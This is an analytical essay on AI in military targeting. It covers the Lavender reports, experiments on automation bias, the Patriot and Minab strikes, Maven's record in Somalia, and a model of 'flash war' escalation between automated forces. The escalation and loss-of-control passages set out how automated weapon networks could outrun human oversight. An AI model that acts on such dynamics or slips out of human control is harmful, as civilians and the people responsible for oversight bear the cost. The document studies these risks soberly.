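The conveyor belt therefore describes defence better than attack. A crew cannot slow down incoming missiles, but an attacker working through a list of buildings can usually wait, though waiting means losing some targets that move.

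### Lavender and the 20-second check

CIGI's *AI at War* summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. The investigation found that Lavender used behaviour, social networks and other data to rate how suspicious people were. In the early weeks of the war, it reportedly marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and their homes as potential targets. Officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

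Hill and Gerras quote two of Lavender's users. One said that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were always waiting. The other spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and reported having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, even 90 targets a day would take only half an hour, far less than a shift, so the number of targets alone doesn't seem to explain such short reviews. The officer may have had other duties, or superiors who wanted results quickly.

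The Israeli army disputes the reports. In April 2024 it said it did not use AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. According to an article in the law journal JUSTICE, the army's general principle is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. An army could follow that principle in every case and still allow its commanders 20 seconds for each decision.

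Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin also doubt the early reports of decisions made in seconds in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the officers are anonymous and the army has an interest in denying their account. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, control lay mainly with whoever set the score at which someone counted as a militant. Lowering that score can add thousands of names at once, and an officer who approves those names one at a time may not know that the standard has changed.

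Staffing was a choice in this case as well. With 100 reviewers on duty round the clock, the army could have checked all 37,000 names in about a month, spending two hours on each. Some of those people would have moved in the meantime, but commanders, not the software, decided how soon to strike.

### Do people defer to machines?

Whether approvers who do have time to assess a strike would use it is a psychological question. Psychologists distinguish automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine, from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine gave no alert.

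In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, said to come from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

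Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Switching can be the right response, though, when the advice is good. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

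Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

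The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Switching more often is sensible if the description is true, but an army that exaggerates its testing could mislead even well-trained users.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in about 44 per cent of trials and civilians in about 45 per cent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These rejection rates are probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so their total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would then count as having rejected good advice.

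*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting. Its researchers built a replica of an AI system used to choose military targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also made people assess the recommendations more thoughtfully.

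This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically believe a computer, but it does not show that they checked either source well enough. Someone can trust software less than a colleague and still trust both too much. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

In an Australian experiment, labels imitating image-recognition software made no statistically significant difference to trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot, whether the labels were right or wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had 81 trainees play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, some of them labelled, and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support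 Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest that the labels made no significant difference because the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and because people tend to trust what they can see for themselves.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. Participants reversed their identifications when an AI agent disagreed with them, even though its disagreement was random.

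These results may be compatible, because the Australian trainees could watch the person on video, while Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made identification uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also switched more often in the harder rounds. People seem to rely more on the machine when they can't see well enough to judge for themselves. An officer at a distant headquarters often lacks a good view, seeing mainly what sensors and software have already selected and labelled.

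The aircraft experiments also differ from war because the machine's advice was wrong about as often as it was right, and no army would keep software that bad for long. A system that is nearly always right is harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not show how cadets would behave after months of good recommendations.

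### The Patriot shootdowns

Supervision by crews did not prevent two fatal accidents with American Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that tracks and classifies whatever is flying nearby and can engage it automatically. The batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate accident, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. In both cases the system had classified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile.

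Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friend from foe. They describe a cascade of human and machine errors, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. That practice matters most here, because an operator who doubted the classification would have had to depart from it with very little time to decide. Teaching operators about automation bias would probably have helped less than changing the default.

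Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that older systems such as the Patriot follow rules written by programmers, so engineers can trace the cause of a failure. Software trained on data is harder to diagnose. After an accident in which it misclassified an aircraft, engineers might not be able to tell a crew which others it would misclassify.

### Can better training, design and staffing restore judgement?

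Errors would still occur without the software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but still opposes letting a machine decide whether to fire in close ground combat.

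People can also ignore a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues report that in 1988 the combat system on the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down, killing all 290 people on board.

In much calmer conditions, the Australian trainees still chose wrongly in 22 per cent of the clear clips and 31 per cent of the blurred ones, and most remained confident when they were wrong. In the researchers' statistical model of the clear clips, the chance of a correct decision was about 94 per cent when a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but 32 per cent when the person carried an oddly shaped camera. The trainees would therefore have shot the person with the camera about two times in three. Good software could prevent some deaths from such mistakes if its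 users paid attention to it, so a fair comparison has to count the errors people make without it.

The main evidence for training comes from West Point cadets, who study AI and military decision-making and followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians did. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took the survey three years after the civilians. The difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused it.

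*Black Box Warfare* offers interface designers encouraging evidence that explanations change how people treat a recommendation, but an explanation can only cover what the system shows. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes two problems. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the other, the workflow narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice. The experiments did not test for this second problem. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure failures to act when the machine gives no prompt, such as failing to look for a clinic it has not marked.

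The simplest remedy is to assign enough people, and the arithmetic shows that a large military could do this for much of its work. The result could even improve on the old process. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which software handles technical detail and people spend more time on larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. This works only if commanders let people spend the time saved on those questions. War on the Rocks blames institutions that prize speed and volume for treating judgement as a source of delay, and the Patriot accidents support that view.

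Reviewing each strike carefully would not necessarily limit the total number of strikes. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require an army to attack every one it finds. Shereshevsky, drawing on work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, argues that limited capacity has helped to keep destruction below the legal maximum. In their illustration, a traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 a year. A careful officer could approve each strike correctly without anyone asking whether the whole campaign justified the destruction. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky does not settle whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without such software.

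The experiments do not support the claim that people who approve AI recommendations inevitably end up approving them without scrutiny. They are much less informative about the situation Hill and Gerras fear, because none of them gave trained officers a long queue of mostly correct recommendations that the officers could not check for themselves. The evidence so far best supports the view that approval can still give real control, but not in an army that uses all the time the software saves to attack more targets.

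## What does the strike on the school in Minab show?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. Outside investigators have established what struck the school and roughly how many people died. The reason the building was a target is much less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and most inside accounts come from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

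### From naval base to target list

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the installation's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also gained its own entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

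The US military's official target database did not reflect these changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst noticed them in 2019 and noted them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the database, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, which still described a naval facility. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on staff to type in changes, and its automated replacement is years late.

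The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall went up, and should have shown the wall. But a reviewer could not have identified the building as a school from the wall alone. To understand what had changed, the reviewer would have needed an older picture for comparison or information about who used the building.

Chatham House cites a Washington Post report that the school was on an American target list. Former military officials told Albergotti that Central Command compiles such lists over decades, that military lawyers examine them, and that people review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who spots something odd can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The officials were describing normal practice, and it is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison for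 Minab.

It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The public does not know who then approved the strike, how long they took or what they saw on their screen. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His belief fits the Pentagon's account of how it uses Maven, but it is not evidence of what happened in this strike.

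### The missiles and the dead

The best account of the attack comes from a UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which published its report on 17 September. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) describes its findings. Tomahawk missiles struck between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., during the school week, and investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. Children moved upstairs, and a second missile soon hit the upper floor.

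*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. YAC News reports "at least 156", which is also the local prosecutor's figure. Earlier counts were higher. Iran reported at least 168 dead, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March. The mission's count is the best available because it is more recent and comes from investigators who answer to neither government.

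The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile meant for the base. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Neither finding shows that the Americans knew they were aiming at a school, since planners could have mistaken the building for part of the base. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the mission made the same war crime finding about a strike on a sports facility that February. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

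The Trump administration at first blamed Iran without offering evidence. Military investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. On 19 May Admiral Cooper, who leads Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but the military has not formally accepted responsibility. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon put off an intelligence review of the strike.

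### What Maven contributed

The most important later disclosure came from Bloomberg in September. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's account, in which officials involved in the unreleased review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Erfan's headline overstates this evidence, because the Pentagon has released no findings and the officials named AI as one of several causes.

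"Recommended" could mean that Maven found the building in sensor data and proposed it as a new target, or that it ranked an existing entry from the target list for attack and so repeated a human mistake. The second seems more likely, because the site had been in the database for years and Albergotti reports that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. But recommending an old entry can still do harm, because an officer who sees it near the top of a ranked list, on a map full of live data, may reasonably assume that someone has checked it recently.

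Early speculation about the strike centred on Claude, the language model inside Maven. Albergotti says it quickly scans and summarises documents, which would not by itself put a building on a target list. An accurate summary of an outdated file would still have passed on the error.

Maven's ability to recognise objects probably mattered little at Minab, because the mistake was about what a building was for. A program that recognised every building perfectly could still have made it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are more than two years old, and the software has changed since.

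### People, software or staffing cuts?

Albergotti's sources blamed intelligence staff, who they thought had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add what they knew to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can search far more material than a human team. That may be true of a program built to compare old and new pictures or search business listings, but if Bloomberg is right, the system that Central Command was using recommended the school.

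Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, also held the command responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and described targeting as a dying career field after the military had spent two decades concentrating on counterterrorism. He said it was hard to find people for targeting jobs even in 2017.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has a bad process for choosing targets, with or without AI. It groups Minab with two earlier American strikes, one in 2015 on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and one in August 2021 that killed 10 civilians after operators misidentified them. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. This history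 makes it hard to treat Minab as a new kind of mistake.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it amplifies existing failures and builds them into the way armed forces work. Arithmetic supports the claim about amplification. Suppose one entry in 200 is dangerously out of date. A force that strikes 100 listed targets a day will make such a mistake every two days on average, while one that strikes 1,000 will make five a day, even if its database is no worse and its officers are just as careful.

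*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials thought the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Critics raised a similar worry at a hearing in Washington in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Software that works as programmed can still be dangerous if it is designed to quickly pass an old label to someone who trusts it.

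Speed is a weaker explanation for the first day, however, because Central Command could prepare its opening targets in advance. A five-minute search for public information on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 11 people. The school was not hidden, although some searches would fail because a reviewer has to match a name in a listing to a particular building.

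Staffing cuts may help explain why nobody did this. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it then hired about 166 people for the work and set up new institutions to support them. Crootof writes that under Hegseth the department scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and closed the institutions. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also listed staffing cuts among the causes of the strike.

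One complication for this argument is that the database entry stayed wrong the whole time the Pentagon had these specialists, even though the analyst had noted the changes at Minab in 2019. The specialists might still have caught the mistake when planners selected the site for attack, because an imminent strike gives people a reason to look closely at one building among many thousands. The cuts are only a plausible contributing cause, because no public evidence shows that anyone who would have reviewed this target had lost their job.

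These explanations are compatible. The underlying human error was years old, and it went uncorrected because the military's systems passed targets towards a strike more readily than they passed corrections back. Gaps between American systems can stop a mistake from spreading, but they can also block its correction. Better integration might have saved the school if it had carried the analyst's note into the target database.

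### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command responded with tighter procedures and wider use of AI. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more publicly available information and must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

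These changes address what seems to have gone wrong. A program that compared the naval label with a map listing might well have flagged the school. But neither Central Command nor Palantir has published error rates for the new checks, so it is hard to judge how well they work.

An invented example shows what the rates would mean. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 planned targets are wrong, and that the software flags four of those five along with a tenth of the correct ones. Analysts would receive about 104 warnings, of which four would concern wrong targets. They could catch those four by examining about a tenth of the list, but only if they still took each warning seriously after seeing dozens of false ones. The fifth wrong target would be among the 896 that the software had not flagged, which people would probably check less closely because of automation bias.

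Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes that building from one strike plan, the old label will stay in the database until someone changes it. A planner using another tool could pick the same building again. The analyst's 2019 note failed for much the same reason. Better detection will not help unless someone has the job of correcting the record.

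### Early Maven strikes in Somalia

A single disaster cannot show whether AI targeting makes mistakes more common. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint analysis by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, tries to answer that question with older data. It compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The arrival date and much of the background come from Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

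Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated from the rows above) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

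Any of several other changes at about the same time could have led to more strikes and more deaths, even without new software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

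Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number of American strikes Maven assisted remains classified. Researchers therefore cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, even within the same period and under the same rules. The Intercept acknowledges this problem and says it is close to impossible to establish AI's role from a large enough sample.

The software seems to have been crude. According to Manson's book, the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10 per cent. These figures are not specific to Somalia, and the developers had used drone footage from there for the first training. Palantir says its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali data do not support that claim, but they also do not show that Maven caused the extra deaths.

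A case from Syria shows more directly how a detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it.

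### Which kind of loss of control?

The Minab strike partly supports the concern about empty approval, because whoever approved it seems to have lacked the information to judge it. They apparently relied on a false label and old imagery, while the warning that could have corrected them was in an unconnected tool. They may have studied the file carefully and still approved the strike.

No public evidence shows that the approving officer was rushed or felt unable to refuse. Unnamed officials briefly mentioned overreliance on AI, which suggests that some staff deferred to Maven, but they did not say who deferred or at which step. The Pentagon could largely settle the matter by disclosing how long reviewers spent on the site and whether their screens showed the age of the intelligence. Until then, the case supports the claim that human approval can fail to catch an error made earlier in the kill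 chain, but it does not show that Maven's speed had reduced the officer's approval to a formality.

The strike is not evidence of runaway escalation, because it was a planned attack at the start of a war that American and Israeli leaders had chosen to begin, and no automated Iranian response helped cause it. It also does not resemble a takeover. The missiles hit the building that American planners had selected, and no report suggests that an intruder altered the data or that Maven pursued its own aims.

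Killing 10 million people would take about 64,000 strikes as deadly as this one. A faulty database could cause many errors, because every planner who uses it can inherit the same mistakes, but each strike would still need its own order and munition. Commanders could also stop to recheck the target list after the first disaster. American forces hit about 12,000 more targets in the following weeks, and the Pentagon has not disclosed how many of those it rechecked because of Minab.

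## Could automated forces escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them?

Only one side's targeting system was involved at Minab, but runaway escalation needs at least two reacting to each other. In the extreme case, called a flash war, two automated forces respond to each other so quickly that a small incident becomes a battle before anyone can step in, even though each force is working as its designers intended.

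Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. Neither government wants a war, so each has programmed its drones to fire only in self-defence. A drone on one side points its targeting radar at an opposing drone to get a better look. The other drone's software treats this as the start of an attack and fires. Twenty drones in the first patrol detect the shot and each fires back once, so the exchange has grown from one shot to twenty more even though every drone followed a cautious rule.

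Something like the opening move happened between two American units in Iraq in 2003. The day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot's radar locked onto an American F-16. Scharre recounts that the pilot fired on the battery and destroyed its radar, though nobody died. The exchange went no further, but both crews belonged to the same military, which would not be true of the drones in the strait.

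### Why complex systems have accidents

Scharre set out much of the reasoning in the 2016 study of operational risk, and was using the name "flash war" by 2018, in an article in Foreign Policy. Much of the study concerns a single force whose weapons go wrong. It relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves no time to correct the result.

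The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Any of these faults alone would have been easy to handle.

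Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are to be expected in the long run, even if they are rare. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Americans and their allies deployed 60 Patriot batteries and flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Even if the chance of a fatal mistake were one in a million per encounter, a million encounters would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one such mistake.

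The theory is better at explaining why accidents happen than at predicting them. It gives no date, so a long run without accidents can't refute it, and an army may retire a system before an accident happens. Scharre also acknowledges that nuclear power and spaceflight have become safer since the 1970s. But operators in those industries all want the system to work safely, while in war an opponent is trying to make it fail. Rivals also keep their software secret, so neither side can find out in advance how the two networks will interact.

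Perrow's theory makes it reasonable to expect that some automated system will one day fire when it shouldn't. Whether the shot leads to a battle depends on how the other side responds.

### When does an exchange grow?

In a simple model of escalation, the first action has size 1, which might represent one missile, and each side responds with *k* times the other's last action. After *n* responses, the latest action has size *k*ⁿ. If each response takes ten seconds and people need ten minutes to intervene, 60 responses occur before they can act.

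| *k* | Size of the 60th response | Total of all actions by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | almost zero | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 61 |
| 1.1 | about 300 | about 3,300 |
| 1.2 | about 56,000 | about 338,000 |

When *k* is 0.8, the exchange dies away, and faster responses only end it sooner. When *k* is 1.2, the action doubles about every 38 seconds. Speed is therefore dangerous only when each response is larger than the one before, but in that case it makes a large difference. If each response took a minute instead of ten seconds, there would be only ten in the ten minutes, and the last would be about six times the size of the first action.

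Human approval can slow escalation even when the people giving it exercise no judgement. Suppose an officer on each side spends 20 seconds approving each response. Each response then takes 30 seconds instead of 10, so 20 of them occur in ten minutes and, by the same arithmetic, the action grows 38-fold instead of 56,000-fold.

Both sides would run out of weapons long before the exchange grew to the larger figures in the table. If each side has 1,000 missiles within reach and the exchange starts with one, the side that fired first runs out after five minutes and 20 seconds, and the other runs out ten seconds later. By then they would have fired about 2,000 missiles, and it would be more than four minutes before people could intervene. If each missile killed 100 people, which is a high figure for missiles aimed at military targets, 200,000 people would die. That would be a disaster, but it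 is 2 per cent of the 10 million deaths that count as a catastrophe here, so a flash war between conventional forces would have to set off something larger to reach that threshold.

If one side responds to each action at 1.5 times its size and the other at 0.6 times, each full round multiplies the size by 0.9, so the exchange shrinks. A country that is restrained enough can therefore prevent runaway escalation without an agreement, though it must accept taking more fire than it returns.

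Real forces have no fixed *k*, and nobody knows its value for any actual pair of networks. Several ordinary practices could push it above 1. A commander may want two missiles fired at each launcher to be sure of destroying it. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) points out that a side whose military AI is powerful but vulnerable may feel that it must use the AI before losing it. And when many machines run similar software, they may all respond to one event, like the twenty drones in the strait. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem among AI agents that shop for people. A small price cut makes many agents switch sellers at once, and then they all respond to the seller's reaction.

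Other things push *k* down. Launchers run out of targets they can locate, and weapons destroyed early in the exchange cannot fire later.

The ten-second response time is also unrealistic for many weapons. A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour needs around 20 minutes to travel 300 kilometres. If the other side waits for the missile to land before responding, people have time to intervene. If its network responds as soon as a sensor detects the launch, the networks could issue 120 rounds of launch orders before the first missile arrives. The model fits best where forces are close together, as drones often are, or where attacks travel through computer networks. It fits distant forces only if they respond to warnings.

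### The stock market crash of 2010

Most discussions of flash war draw on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated traders reacted to one another and American share prices briefly collapsed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the event from records of individual trades and from the official investigation.

At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the contracts at first. As the price fell, they sold their holdings, which pushed it down further. Trading volume rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, which allowed the program to sell faster.

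The futures fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By the end, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, described a final drop of 12.75 points, or about 1 per cent, in roughly half a second.

That drop set off an automatic safeguard, which stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4 per cent. The pause covered only the futures, so it did not stop some individual shares from falling further, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

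The cause of the crash is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made it worse but did not start it. Scharre notes that American prosecutors later charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and that a regulator held the trader partly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. An enemy could try something similar against a weapons network by learning how it reacts and then deliberately provoking a reaction, a tactic Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

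The crash shows that automated systems can drive each other to an extreme that none of their owners wants, and that an automatic halt can work at machine speed. Nobody had to understand the crash within those five seconds, because the exchange had decided beforehand when trading would stop.

Armed forces would find this trading halt hard to copy. Every order for the futures went through one exchange, which could stop all traders at once, so none lost an advantage by stopping. Scharre observes that war has no such arbiter "to call 'time out'". If one country pauses, it has to trust that its enemy will pause too. A falling share price also attracts buyers, which helps to end a crash, but a weakened enemy may invite another attack. Mistaken attacks also can't be undone, unlike obviously mistaken trades, which stock exchanges can cancel.

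Rivals could try to agree on a substitute, such as a rule that certain systems stop for a fixed time after an unexpected clash. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre asked whether the United States, Russia and China had any room to agree on how they build AI into their forces. Even with an agreement, a country would need a way to tell within seconds whether the other side was honouring it.

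### What has happened so far

There is no recorded case of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can stop them, but several works on AI risk repeat the idea. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a version of the 2010 stock market flash crash with missiles instead of shares. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if several countries adopt automatic retaliation, a false alarm could become a full-scale war. These scenarios are reasonable, but repeating them adds no evidence that they are likely.

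The clean record of automated defences offers only limited reassurance. Countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, and by 2016 at least 30 had systems with modes that fire unless a person intervenes. But Scharre told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that militaries had seldom used these modes in combat. The systems also mostly shoot at incoming missiles and rockets. Destroying a missile in flight gives the enemy's network little to respond to, so their record is weak evidence about how safe weapons that strike back at the launcher would be.

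Offensive autonomous weapons have a much shorter history. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which AI software guided a group of drones that their operators could no longer control. The software had learned to look for fuel canisters. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls it the first reported case of autonomous weapons used against civilians. Although people had lost control of the drones, the attack could not have become a flash war because only one side's machines were choosing targets.

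In the same interview, Scharre estimated that large-scale machine warfare was several decades away, and noted that drones in Ukraine were mostly remotely piloted and did not work together. The Zaporizhzhia attack suggests that the reliance on remote piloting is starting to change, but it does not show that opposing swarms will soon be able to fight each other without people.

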